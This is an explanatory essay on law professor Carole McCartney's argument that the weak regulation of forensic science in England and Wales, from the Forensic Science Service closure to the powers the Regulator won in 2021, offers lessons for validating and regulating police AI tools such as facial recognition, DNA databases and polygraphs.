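# Carole McCartney on what forensic science regulation teaches about police algorithms

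## McCartney's argument and the terms it uses

Carole McCartney is a British professor of law and criminal justice who studies how the police and the courts use science. Most of her work concerns forensic science in England and Wales, including DNA and fingerprint databases, the laboratories that examine evidence, and the bodies that check those laboratories. In recent years she has extended that work to police software such as facial recognition. She argues, both alone and with co-authors, that police forces are adopting algorithms much as they once adopted forensic methods, with little evidence to support them and under standards that nobody can enforce.

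McCartney's comparison draws on British history. The government closed the Forensic Science Service (FSS), the state-owned laboratory service for England and Wales, in 2012. The Forensic Science Regulator, an office created in 2007, sets quality standards for forensic science but had no legal powers until Parliament legislated for them in 2021.

### From DNA to police software

McCartney has worked on wrongful convictions for about as long as she has worked on DNA. In 2005, as a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, she set up an Innocence Project, a university scheme that investigates possible wrongful convictions. In 2006 she published a book on forensic identification. She then managed the project behind a 2007 report on police use of DNA and fingerprints by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body. The European Court of Human Rights drew on that report when it ruled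 against the UK's rules on keeping DNA, according to *The Future of Forensic Bioinformation* (2010), by McCartney, Williams and Wilson.

She later moved to Northumbria University, where she founded a research group on science and justice, and then to the University of Leicester. Her Leicester staff profile, *Professor Carole McCartney*, lists papers on how well the national DNA database works, police storage of old evidence, the accreditation of forensic laboratories, and whether the Forensic Science Regulator was fit for purpose. So she had spent years studying who checks forensic work before she wrote much about AI.

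McCartney's work on AI comes mainly through PROBabLE Futures, a four-year project on probabilistic AI in law enforcement, meaning systems that output likelihoods, not certainties. Marion Oswald of Northumbria leads the project, and McCartney is a co-investigator. In the University of Leicester's announcement of the grant, *Major funding for flagship research project on AI in Law Enforcement*, McCartney said she would contribute her knowledge of biometric and forensic technologies and their regulation, and run the project's partnerships and impact work.

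The project's method includes learning from the past. Paul and Lawal, in *PROBabLE Futures hosts workshop on 'AI in Law Enforcement'*, describe an event at which Oswald and McCartney presented the guiding principles and the team then went through four policy papers. One covered forensic DNA profiling, and the others drew lessons from healthcare, from polygraphs, and from breathalysers and speed cameras.

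### What the police are using

An algorithmic tool is software that matches, scores, predicts or sorts people, places or evidence for the police or the courts. It need not involve machine learning. Some current examples from England and Wales:

- Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people as they pass.
- Video analytics software searches hours of CCTV footage for a particular object or item of clothing. Cumbria Constabulary has trialled one such product, BriefCam.
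- Hot-spot prediction estimates where and when crime is likely, from data such as past locations and the weather forecast.
- Call triage sorts calls to 101, the police non-emergency number, so that those meant for another agency go there.

Nobody had a full list of these tools until recently. When peers asked McCartney in 2021 what the police were using, she said she couldn't answer and didn't know who could. In June 2026, Northumbria University announced that the project had counted 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system, of which 27 were live and about 34 on trial. Commercial vendors supplied 52% of them. The count doesn't exactly match the definition above. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), the project's interim report, covers only tools that learn from data, which leaves out simpler scoring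 systems. It also covers generative tools that summarise case files or draft interview questions. McCartney is not one of its seven authors.

According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), individual chief officers decide when and how their forces use AI, within general law such as the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act.

### Validation, accreditation and regulation

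Three words do much of the work in this debate, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

Validation is testing that shows a method does what people use it for, with known error rates, in the conditions where they will use it. Accreditation is an outside body's finding that an organisation is competent to carry out stated activities to a stated standard. For British forensic laboratories, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the usual standard is ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. Regulation is the broader work of setting requirements, checking whether people meet them, and acting when they don't. A regulator can leave much of the checking to UKAS, and can lack any means of acting on the results.

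Validation applies to a method and accreditation to an organisation, and either can exist without the other. Suppose a laboratory uses software to compare faces in CCTV stills with custody photographs. Before relying on it, the staff test it on 1,000 pairs of sharp, front-facing photographs, each pair showing two different people. The software reports a match for ten pairs, so its false positive rate (how often it matches photographs of different people) is 1%. The staff write up the test, train the examiners, keep good records and follow their written procedure every time. UKAS assessors visit, see all this and accredit the laboratory.

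But the stills in real cases come from a camera above a shop door at night, and nobody has measured how often the software picks the wrong person from pictures like those. The error rate might be 2% or 20%. The court therefore lacks the error rate it needs, even though the certificate is genuine and the laboratory follows its procedure well.

A demanding assessor should catch this, since ISO 17025 requires laboratories to validate their methods for the intended use. In 2010, however, McCartney and colleagues recorded a fear that accreditation "may prove to be superficial". The reverse failure is also possible, since a careless laboratory can contaminate a sample even when it uses a well-validated method such as DNA profiling.

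### The argument in steps

Laid out plainly, the argument runs:

1. Many forensic methods came into use on weak scientific foundations.
2. Voluntary standards did not secure compliance.
3. Police forces are adopting algorithmic tools in similar conditions.
4. So enforceable standards should come before wide use.

These steps rest on different texts, and McCartney is the sole author of only some of the words.

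McCartney herself made the point about weak science, in oral evidence on 22 June 2021 at the first session of the inquiry recorded in the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). She said that many forensic and biometric technologies rest on "very sketchy scientific foundations", and cited an earlier Lords report which had found that the underlying research was often lacking. In the same session she called the DNA database scientifically valid and reliable, so her criticism applies to many forensic methods but not all. Anyone using it against a given tool therefore has to say which forensic method that tool resembles.

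The clearest statement that voluntary standards failed is in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, a submission to the Home Office from February 2026. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) write in paragraph 5.1 that the lesson of forensic regulation is that "voluntary guidance without enforceable authority is insufficient to ensure compliance with standards". This is a joint statement by thirteen authors, with Oswald listed first and McCartney second. They cite no source for it, so the claim depends entirely on what happened under the Forensic Science Regulator.

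This fits what McCartney had long been saying. In 2010 she, Williams and Wilson reported concern about the Regulator's lack of "teeth" and wrote, of DNA governance generally, that self-regulatory systems are prone to failure. She put it more bluntly to the Lords in 2021, saying that "You can write codes of practice until the cows come home" but it makes no difference if no one is watching whether people respect them.

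McCartney's claim that police algorithms are arriving in similar conditions draws on both kinds of text. She told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that companies persuade officers, who are under pressure to do more with less, that a product will deliver results quickly and cheaply. She also objected to calling it a "trial" when a force puts a technology "out into the wild" and monitors it, as South Wales Police did with facial recognition.

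Five years later, Oswald and colleagues added findings from interviews. Some vendors repackage a basic tool, such as a general language model, as a bespoke product without disclosing how it works. The 43 forces often try to solve the same problem separately and buy incompatible tools. A rigorous evaluation can take up to 30% of a project's budget, which gives a force a reason to accept the supplier's assurances instead.

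By December 2025 Taka and colleagues had carried out 16 of those interviews, including nine with police officers from seven forces. That is enough to show that the problems exist, but too few to show how common they are. Northumbria University also reports real value in transcription, redaction and crime analysis when the tool is carefully designed, matched to a defined problem and properly evaluated, and the project doesn't hold that police AI is generally worthless. The comparison with forensic science seems closest for tools that identify a person or produce evidence for a trial, and weaker for software that routes phone calls.

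McCartney concludes that standards should be in place before the police adopt a technology, because it is hard to withdraw afterwards. Soon someone can say that it caught a murderer, and that one success draws attention away from its cost, its errors and the cases in which it did nothing. She told the Lords that she favoured prevention because New Zealand was the only country she knew of that was scaling back its use of DNA technologies. She and colleagues made a similar point in 2010, when they called it "a matter of regret" that the UK had not properly set up a regulator before opening forensic science to private providers.

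She has been less consistent about who should do the enforcing. The 2010 report suggested an independent statutory body to govern police DNA and fingerprint data. In 2021, when a peer asked how anyone could monitor what 43 forces were using, she said she was "loath" to suggest yet another organisation and would look first to the National Police Chiefs' Council, itself a police body. By 2026 she had put her name to a call for a strong, central and independent regulator.

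### Viability, legitimacy, acceptability

The standards in that argument need some content, and McCartney offered the Lords a three-part test.

Viability concerns whether a technology works, including whether it is valid and reliable, what standards apply to it, and whether there is quality assurance. She called this the scientific leg. Legitimacy concerns whether its use is lawful, which covers human rights, data protection, enforceable limits on the data, and whether the use is necessary and proportionate. Acceptability concerns whether society should want it, including whether it is ethical, whether anyone oversees it and answers for it, and whether it is worth the money given what else the money could buy. She said a regulatory framework that leaves out any one of the three would not work.

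The test's three terms predate the debate about police AI. *Transnational exchange of forensic DNA* (McCartney, Wilson and Williams, 2011) used them in its subtitle. That paper was about the Prüm arrangements, under which European states search one another's DNA databases, and it used the terms to group the difficulties as technical and scientific, legal, or ethical and socioeconomic. By 2021 McCartney was using the terms as requirements rather than as headings for analysis.

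The DNA database shows what goes wrong when any of the three is missing. In 2001 the police arrested an eleven-year-old known as S and, separately, a man named Marper, and took DNA from both. Neither was convicted, but the police refused to destroy the samples. In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that keeping them was a disproportionate interference with private life. The state's use of DNA profiling was unlawful even though the method worked and its reliability was not at issue in the case.

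A tool can also be lawful without being accurate. Parliament can authorise polygraph tests for offenders on parole, but that does not make a polygraph able to detect lies. A tool could also be both accurate and lawful and still be a poor use of a police budget. McCartney warned the Lords that debates about facial recognition tend to narrow to its error rate, when there is a further question of whether people want it "even if it does work".

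The three parts aren't fully independent, though. A court or regulator can't judge whether an intrusion is necessary without evidence of what it achieves, as McCartney said when peers asked about the law. A tool that doesn't work is therefore hard to defend on any of the three, because it has no benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy or the expense. But proof that a tool works settles only the first part.

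Under current policy, PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, will test and benchmark tools for accuracy. According to the Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, it will not judge whether it is ethical for a force to use a tool. That decision stays with the chief officer, who is also the person who wants the tool.

The test doesn't say how low an error rate must be, or how much public unease is too much. McCartney declined to give a general checklist of ethical principles because, she said, everything depends on the technology and its context. She also admitted that there was nowhere to send public views on police technology once researchers had collected them, which leaves it unclear who would decide whether a tool is acceptable.

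Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics who gave evidence alongside McCartney, had a different objection. She told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that it is dangerous to move on to law and accountability before settling what society wants from these tools. Software that finds patterns in past violence could be used to send officers to make arrests, or to send mediators and social services. Somebody has to choose between these uses before asking McCartney's three questions, which apply to either one.

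## Forensic science without a state laboratory or an enforceable standard

### A regulator without powers

The government created the Forensic Science Regulator in 2007, after decades of trouble with scientific evidence. Wrongful convictions in the 1970s and 1980s had led to two Royal Commissions, and a scheme to register individual experts, begun in 1999, was failing to pay for itself. In 2005 a Commons committee asked for an advisory council to oversee forensic science and its market, but ministers appointed one person instead. This history comes from the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science's *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025), the report of an inquiry launched by a parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice. McCartney was one of the commission's seven members, so its findings are not independent of hers.

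The Regulator's job was to set quality standards and to see that suppliers obtained accreditation. The same standards applied to companies, police forces and people working alone. The Regulator published them as codes, with a compliance deadline for each kind of work, and left inspections to UKAS. UKAS works on a four-year cycle. In the first year it reviews an organisation's whole quality system and sends specialists to check each discipline. In the other three years it checks only a sample, which takes about three days even at a modestly sized organisation.

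The Regulator could not penalise anyone who missed an accreditation deadline. Private laboratories still had a reason to comply, because their police customers expected accreditation, but police laboratories had no such customers to lose. In 2014 private companies told the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, that forces' own laboratories might undercut them by delaying accreditation. The voluntary system was therefore weakest where the police were both supplier and customer, as they are with any software they build themselves.

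In *The UK Forensic Science Regulator*, McCartney and Nsiah Amoako reviewed the office's first ten years. They credited it with significant progress on its early aims, but judged the model only partially effective at reducing the risks of forensic science. The Regulator was short of money and lacked meaningful powers, and accreditation was inconsistent.

### Closing the Forensic Science Service

The FSS had begun charging police forces directly in 1991. Forces held their own forensic budgets and could choose between providers, and by the late 2000s the FSS was losing money despite a £50 million government grant and about 60% of the market. In December 2010 ministers announced that they would close it, citing losses of £2 million a month. They said they wanted no continuing state interest in a forensics provider by March 2012. A Commons committee later called the £2 million figure "flawed"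 and "simplistic". The closure cost an estimated £78 million, equal to 39 months of the losses ministers had cited.

Police spending explains much of the trouble. Between 2005 and 2010, forces' total forensic spending fell from £355 million to £319 million. Their spending on outside suppliers fell much faster, from £190 million to £138 million, because they were doing more of the work themselves. The companies that took over from the FSS entered this shrinking market. The government had predicted that it would be worth £110 million in 2015, but in 2013–14 forces spent only about £60 million through the national purchasing framework, although they also bought some services outside it.

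Three companies (LGC Forensics, Cellmark and Key Forensics) and police forces' own laboratories were left to do the forensic work. Key needed a £1.8 million rescue loan in 2018. Eurofins, which had absorbed LGC's forensic business, later took over a nearly insolvent Cellmark. According to the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, Eurofins now does more than 85% of the work that forces send out.

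In November 2018, McCartney told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the FSS had been a world leader in research, and that she had seen tables in which it published more articles than the rest of the country put together (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2018). She said private laboratories competing on price could not justify research with no guaranteed return. Universities might have filled the gap, but funders were sometimes reluctant to pay for such applied work. Without grants there were no doctoral students, which meant fewer researchers later.

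She also told them that specialisms such as paint, glass and fibre analysis were disappearing because police forces asked for them too rarely to keep anyone in business. She thought relations between detectives and scientists had fractured. They had once planned investigations together, but now an officer in a central unit decided which tests the force would buy, and a scientist might receive a bag of powder with no idea what the case was about.

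David Ormerod, a law professor giving evidence beside McCartney, had heard from defence lawyers about a case in which bicarbonate of soda was mistaken for a Class A drug. McCartney guessed that the scientist had identified the powder correctly but that the finding was lost in an abbreviated report. The case is an anecdote, and neither witness knew where the mistake had occurred, but it shows how a correct test can still mislead when the scientist does not know what the police were asking.

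Nobody in government seemed responsible for dealing with these problems. In 2018 McCartney called the system opaque and said it had no way of learning from its results. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), she said no minister had forensic science in their remit. When the Westminster commissioners asked the Ministry of Justice for a meeting, officials repeatedly told them there was nobody to talk to.

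How much of this follows from the closure is open to argument. In 2018 McCartney blamed the closure and privatisation for lost expertise, but the commissioners, including McCartney, don't want the FSS back. They write that it had backlogs and was slow to address its mistakes, and that the early market was faster, cheaper and often more inventive. Their co-chair Angela Gallop, a forensic scientist, credits private companies with helping to solve the murders of Stephen Lawrence and Rachel Nickell. Gallop made her name setting up and running forensic laboratories, so she is not neutral about the market, but the spending figures support her view that problems with money and governance caused most of the damage. Ministers created a market in which the police were almost the only customer, and then cut police budgets.

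### The fingerprint deadline

Fingerprint work provides the clearest test of what making a standard legally binding adds. Police forces run their own fingerprint bureaux, where examiners compare marks from crime scenes with prints on file. The Regulator told the bureaux to obtain accreditation by October 2018, but the deadline wasn't binding and few forces met it. Regulations then made accreditation compulsory from March 2019, and compliance rose. The requirement came from an EU decision meant to help member states trust one another's DNA and fingerprint results, not from any new power for the Regulator.

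In Hansard's *Forensic Science and the Criminal Justice System (S&T Committee Report)* (2021), the Home Office minister Baroness Williams relayed the former Regulator's view that being unable to enforce standards had slowed compliance. The Regulator was best placed to judge, though regulators tend to want more powers.

The two dates are only five months apart, and other things could explain the rise. Initial accreditation can take months, so a bureau that was nearly ready in October might well have finished by spring without any new law. Any force that knew a legal duty was coming in March also had a reason to treat the October date as optional. In that case the law would have lowered the first figure as well as raising the second, and a before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect.

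Standards for digital forensics (the examination of phones and computers) have had statutory backing since 2023, but the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science still found widespread apprehension there about complying. McCartney told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the accreditation requirement had caused such obstacles at crime scenes that she believed it had been suspended. Compulsion probably did speed up the fingerprint bureaux, which do one well-defined job. It is much less clear that a legal duty would work as quickly on police AI, where the tools change every few months.

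Besides, the fingerprint episode is about certificates. A rise in the number of accredited bureaux doesn't tell anyone whether examiners made fewer mistakes.

### The 2021 Act and what the Code covers

Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021, and its powers took effect in October 2023 along with the first statutory Code of Practice. The Regulator can now investigate anyone whose forensic work seems to create a substantial risk of harming an investigation or prejudicing the course of justice. The Regulator can demand documents and issue a compliance notice, which may order changes or forbid the work until the provider has made them. The provider can appeal to a tribunal. If the provider ignores the notice, the Regulator can ask a court for an injunction.

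Breaching the Code is not an offence in itself, but a court can take a breach into account, for instance when deciding whether to admit the evidence. The threshold for an investigation is also fairly high, and a missed accreditation date may not meet it.

The second version of the Code has been in force since October 2025. It divides forensic science into 51 activities and sets standards for 36 of them. The activities fall into six groups: examining incidents; biology; drugs, toxicology and noxious materials; marks, traces and patterns; digital work; and managing cases and data.

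The Code regulates activities rather than technologies, so it covers an algorithmic tool only when someone uses the tool for a listed activity. Software that separates a mixed DNA sample into individual profiles falls under biology, and software that extracts messages from a seized phone falls under digital work. Predicting crime hot-spots and sorting 101 calls fall under none of the six groups, so the Regulator has no standard for them, even if they affect where officers go.

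Facial recognition does not fall clearly on either side of this line. When an examiner compares a CCTV still with a custody photograph and reports the result to a court, the work closely resembles the Code's pattern and digital activities. A live facial recognition alert is different, because it prompts an officer to stop someone in the street and may never become evidence. The Code exists to protect criminal investigations and trials, and someone the police stop by mistake and then release never goes to trial.

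The Code has gaps even for the tools it covers. Fifteen of the 51 activities have no standard yet, and the Code does not regulate interpretation, the step from a test result to a statement about what it implies in the case. The lack of regulation of interpretation is a serious omission for algorithms. Niamh Nic Daeid, a forensic scientist who gave evidence with McCartney in 2025, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that different programs for separating mixed DNA can produce different results from the same data. A court therefore needs someone to explain how much weight a program's result deserves.

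### Why legal powers have not been enough

McCartney and Nsiah Amoako found that forensic scandals had involved accredited providers. The Westminster commissioners name three, Randox, LGC Forensics and Cellmark, that had serious quality failures while fully accredited by UKAS. Failures in toxicology, the testing of samples for drugs and poisons, led to mass re-testing, some of it abroad. A law requiring all providers to be accredited can't prevent failures that accreditation misses.

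Getting and keeping accreditation would also cost even the smallest firm tens of thousands of pounds a year, Gallop told peers. Many defence experts work alone or in very small groups, and a lot of them have left the field. Their departure removes a check on the prosecution's evidence, because a defence expert is often the person who catches an error before trial. The commissioners also heard of crime scene investigators who left traces uncollected for fear of breaking the rules, and of staff who spent their time validating methods that were already out of date.

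Most of this evidence comes from people who pay the fees or work under the rules. The commissioners drew on 111 consultation responses, 12 detailed written submissions and eight sessions of oral evidence. That is enough to show that the complaints are common, but not to measure the harm. The commissioners acknowledge that nobody has independently assessed the system's effects, and they call for an independent assessment.

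The Forensic Science Regulator defended accreditation in written evidence, arguing that independent assessment is essential in such a fragmented market because the quality of work would otherwise vary between providers. The commissioners accept the need for outside checks, but they object to the price of accreditation and to a standard designed for routine laboratory tests.

A harder problem is that the Regulator may be unable to use the new powers because of the disruption that would follow. Gallop said that when the Regulator sets the police a deadline, forces reply that they can't meet it and that the system will fall apart if they have to stop testing, and the deadline is moved. Eurofins is so large that if it had to stop work, no other company could take on most of it. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published its own report in February 2026, after an inquiry prompted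 partly by the Commission's work. The accompanying news release, *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, includes a warning that the Regulator may be unwilling to punish a near-monopoly.

Ruth Morgan, a forensic scientist at University College London, advised the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on its 2019 report. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), she said there had been too much focus on statutory powers. The 2019 report had also recommended that the Regulator reform how the police buy forensic services, but that recommendation was not carried out. Her criticism also applies to the lesson that McCartney and her co-authors draw for police AI. They are right that guidance without authority was too weak, but a regulator with full legal authority will still hesitate to ban a tool if every force depends on it and no other supplier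 exists.

### Who should run forensic science

The government now plans a national forensic service as part of its wider police reform. The main dispute is now whether forensic science should be independent of the police, as both the Westminster commissioners and the peers want.

McCartney argued for separating forensic science from the police when she spoke to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2025. "Police are not scientists", she said, and she argued that unconscious bias is a greater danger than anyone asking for a result to be changed. People who work inside a police organisation absorb its aims. Baroness Neuberger asked whether this would be true even of civilian scientists employed by a force. Gallop thought it would, if only because they would be watching the force's budget. Scientists choose which items to test and what to look for, and those choices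 affect what they find.

Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the Commission's report was helpful but disagreed with it about separation. The Justice Gap reports the government's argument that a new National Police Service would develop technology and deploy it across the country more quickly, and would plan the workforce nationally. The argument has some merit, since a single service could at least keep track of spending. At present, 43 forces make their own decisions, and The Justice Gap's *Crisis in forensics* (2026) reports that Jones admitted to peers that the government did not know how much was being spent on forensic services.

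Morgan was also cautious about taking the work away from the police. She told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the police may have the most invested in forensic science working, and that any new model has to bring policing, law and science together. Scotland offers a possible middle course. Its forensic laboratory and police force both come under the Scottish Police Authority, but what Nic Daeid called a "sterile corridor" keeps either from directing the other. Scottish forensic scientists also examine crime scenes and compare fingerprints, which the police mostly do in England and Wales.

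The peers pointed to the Scottish arrangement in February 2026. They said any new national service must operate independently of the police, and they asked for a National Institute for Forensic Science to be set up that year without waiting for police reform. The UK Government replied on 21 April in *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026). Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, called the response "lacklustre" that June when it introduced a member's review of the affair.

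McCartney also worries that forensic science will lose the competition for money if it is left inside police reform. She told the peers in 2025 that funds were going to AI, digital work and facial recognition vans while forensic science was badly underfunded, because nobody could show what return forensic science gave. The Home Office had begun a project to measure that return, but the project ended before reaching an answer.

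## What counts as proof that a police tool works: DNA, facial recognition and polygraphs

McCartney complained that nobody could show what forensic science achieved for the money spent on it, and the same complaint applies to police technology generally. A method can be accurate and still achieve little, so evidence of accuracy doesn't show that it is worth having. DNA profiling is very reliable, but its effect on crime is hard to measure. Facial recognition has done well in test conditions, but there is much less evidence from its use on the street. Use of the polygraph has spread despite unfavourable research.

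### What validation involves

Validating a police tool starts with defining its use. Sylvie Delacroix told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee in 2021 that nobody can say whether a predictive tool works without agreeing what it is meant to predict. Predicting burglary might be manageable, but predicting "future crime" is not, because most crimes never reach police records. Developers therefore often train these tools on arrests. Such a tool could predict arrests very well and still predict crime poorly, since arrests also depend on where officers go and whom they stop.

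The test data then have to resemble real cases, and in the earlier example of the night-time CCTV stills, the laboratory's data did not. The problem is common. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found that evaluators tested tools on narrow tasks in controlled conditions and relied on users' own reports of time saved. It found no study of what happened to the people in cases where the tools were used.

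Testers also need to report false positives and misses separately, because a tool can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If a camera scans 50,000 people, ten of them wanted, and never raises an alert, it correctly classifies 99.98% of the crowd but misses all ten wanted people.

Measurement uncertainty is the amount by which a result might be wrong even when the measurement was done properly. The drink-drive limit in England and Wales is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. If an instrument reads 37 but could be wrong by three either way, the driver may be under the limit. Facial recognition has the same problem near its match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. A face that scores just above the threshold in one photograph might score below it in another taken a second later.

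Testing a tool should include testing the person who uses it. McCartney told the peers that users who don't understand how a system works can't spot when it has failed. PROBabLE Futures' *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, a brief from a November 2025 workshop run with police chiefs and the Home Office, says that evaluating language models includes assessing how well they work within police workflows. Paul and Lawal report that people at another of the project's workshops kept returning to the comparison with a police dog. The dog may indicate drugs, but the handler, who knows its training and its limits, interprets the signal and makes the decision.

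The comparison with dogs is helpful up to a point. A handler keeps working with the same dog, whereas suppliers update their software frequently. A new version, a new camera or a different threshold can change the error rates, so someone has to test the system again.

Testing each tool separately may not be enough. *AI and Biodata in Policing and Criminal Justice* (2025), a conference paper on the lessons of earlier technologies, warns about "chaining", in which one AI system uses another's output. If three chained systems are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time.

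### DNA: a valid method whose benefit is hard to measure

DNA profiling meets most of these requirements. The police can take a sample from anyone they arrest for a recordable offence, usually by swabbing the inside of the cheek. An accredited laboratory examines 16 areas of the person's DNA and records each as a pair of numbers, along with a marker for sex. Staff load the profile onto the national database and search it against profiles from crime scenes. The chance that two unrelated people share a full profile is less than one in a billion, according to *Supplementary content* from the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board, which oversees the database.

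That number measures only the chance of a coincidental match. An officer can put two people's swabs in each other's bags, a laboratory can contaminate or misread a sample, and database staff can enter a record wrongly. The board lists all of these as known kinds of error, and a more distinctive profile doesn't prevent a mix-up in the custody suite. Running the database is a forensic activity under the 2021 Act, but the Code of Practice doesn't yet apply to it.

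Partial DNA profiles are weaker evidence than full ones. In a hypothetical example, a degraded bloodstain yields a partial profile that one person in a million would share. A search of five million records would produce about five matches by chance, even if the person who left the blood is not in the database.

McCartney told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee in 2021 that the DNA database helps to solve around 0.3% of crimes. This is a share of all the crimes supposed to have happened in a year, not just those in which investigators found DNA. In an invented year with a million crimes, the database would help with 3,000. If investigators recovered usable DNA from only 6,000 scenes, it would have helped in half the cases where it could. Both figures would be correct, but someone defending the database would quote the 50% and a sceptic would quote the 0.3%.

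Her figure also counts a murder and a stolen bicycle equally. McCartney acknowledged that the database does better in some cases than in others, and if those include many killings and rapes, 0.3% greatly understates its value. But the figure could also overstate the benefit, because the crimes the database "helps to solve" can include ones where detectives would have caught the offender anyway. Measuring the real benefit would require comparing similar cases investigated with and without the database.

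The Home Office (2025) is more positive, saying that the database board's latest annual report, for 2024–25, highlights the continued value of DNA and fingerprints in solving crimes. They are surely valuable, but a database can help in thousands of cases without anyone knowing how many would otherwise have gone unsolved, or whether spending the same money on detectives would have solved more crimes.

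McCartney thinks the rest of the system limits what DNA can do. She quoted two researchers, Leary and Pease, who compared the DNA database to a great sandwich filling between slices of stale bread. A match is of little use if the police don't follow it up or the case collapses before trial. The same would be true of a very good algorithm's results, and an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

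Parliament let the DNA database grow well before anyone had settled these questions. In 2001 it allowed the police to keep DNA from people who were never convicted, and in 2003 it passed a law letting them take samples on arrest, without waiting for a charge. In the Marper case, the government argued that keeping unconvicted people's DNA was necessary and proportionate because the database addressed crime. It lost in 2008.

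A defeat in the European Court of Human Rights led Parliament to put limits on the database four years later, in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police must now normally destroy the physical sample once a laboratory has produced a profile from it, and within six months at the latest. Depending on the circumstances, they may keep the profile indefinitely or for three to five years, or must destroy it immediately.

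### Facial recognition: trials and tests

McCartney objected that in its facial recognition "trials", South Wales Police had simply deployed the technology and watched what happened. What counts as a trial matters more now than in 2021, since about half the AI tools that Northumbria University counted are at the trial or pilot stage.

A trial in the scientific sense would settle in advance what counts as success, who goes on the list of wanted people and where the cameras stand. Volunteers whose faces are on the list would walk past at known times, since otherwise nobody could tell how many people the system missed. The trial would also compare the results with what the same officers could have done without the cameras.

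South Wales Police seems to have fallen short on at least part of this. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that the rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist and gave no criteria for choosing where to use facial recognition. The judges were concerned with legality, but the gap is also a scientific problem, because if officers can change the watchlist and location as they like, a good result one day is weak evidence that the system will work the next.

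The force had some reason to test the cameras in public, because validation requires testing in the conditions of use and no laboratory can fully reproduce a crowded shopping street. McCartney's criticism is strongest on the tests' lack of a design. Charles Raab, a political scientist who gave evidence beside her, added the ethical difficulty that officers pull real people aside during such an experiment.

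London's Metropolitan Police can cite a proper test of its facial recognition technology, carried out in 2023 by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. At a match threshold of 0.6, the NPL found no statistically significant differences in performance between the races and genders tested, but lowering the threshold introduced racial bias. *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and two colleagues, explains that the police rely on this evaluation to show that they are meeting their equality duties. All four work with McCartney on PROBabLE Futures, but she is not an author.

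"No statistically significant difference" means that the test could not distinguish any difference from chance. When errors are rare, that is fairly weak reassurance. Suppose, to invent an example, that a system wrongly flags one in 10,000 people from one group and two in 10,000 from another. A test with 5,000 people from each group would produce, on average, half an error in the first group and one in the second, far too few to show that the second group faces twice the risk. The more accurate the system, the harder such a difference is to detect. Oswald and colleagues want repeated testing on the street that covers image quality, lighting, the threshold and the people passing.

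An officer can't judge how far to trust an alert from the error rate alone, even if it has been measured perfectly. In another invented example, a camera scans 50,000 passers-by, ten of whom are wanted, and finds nine of the ten.

| False alerts | Number in this crowd | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 people | about 50 | 9 | about 15% |
| 1 per 10,000 people | about 5 | 9 | about 64% |

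A facial recognition system with a false positive rate of one in a thousand still sends officers mostly towards the wrong people, because almost everybody in the crowd is innocent. Even the better system will produce about five false alerts on a street where only one wanted person walks by, so at best one alert in six will be right. That proportion depends on the crowd, so suppliers cannot promise it and laboratories cannot certify it.

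Whether the tool works therefore depends partly on where police use it and whom they put on the watchlist. The Met uses lists of 10,000 to 17,000 names, and its policy doesn't require everyone on a list to have some connection with the location. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the High Court that positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, ranging from zero to 0.16%. On lists of the Met's size, 0.06% would be roughly six to ten people.

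Oswald and colleagues ask what such a figure implies about effectiveness. I don't think

 the percentage settles much, because it is low mainly for the reason that most people on a list never walk past the camera. Six wanted people in a day could be a good return if they are dangerous and a handful of officers found them, or a poor one if it took thirty officers to find six shoplifters. The missing evidence is the comparison with other uses of those officers' time. The police also routinely delete each watchlist after the operation, which protects privacy but stops anyone checking later whom the cameras missed.

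The case for facial recognition is still easy to see, since no officer can memorise 10,000 faces. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the High Court's ruling an "important victory for public safety". Biometric Update's *UK government defending police use of facial recognition* reports that Shaun Thompson, who brought the case, is a black community worker who campaigns against knife crime, and that officers detained him in 2024 after a false match. He lost because the judges found the Met's September 2024 policy detailed enough to be lawful. His lawyers did not challenge the NPL's methods, so the judges did not have to decide how good the accuracy evidence was.

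### Polygraphs

A polygraph records signs such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The inference is the weak point, because a truthful person may also sweat from fear.

McCartney told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that she found it "frankly baffling" that polygraph testing was spreading in counterterrorism, probation and parole, although research from around the world had shown it to be unreliable. She called this spread almost a symptom of austerity. Baroness Kennedy, a barrister with long experience of terrorism cases, suggested that fear makes it easier to promote the unacceptable.

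Defenders of polygraphs in probation usually argue that the test encourages offenders to disclose things their supervisors can act on, such as contact with a child or a breach of licence. This is different from the claim McCartney was attacking, because on this view the test can be useful even if it doesn't detect lies.

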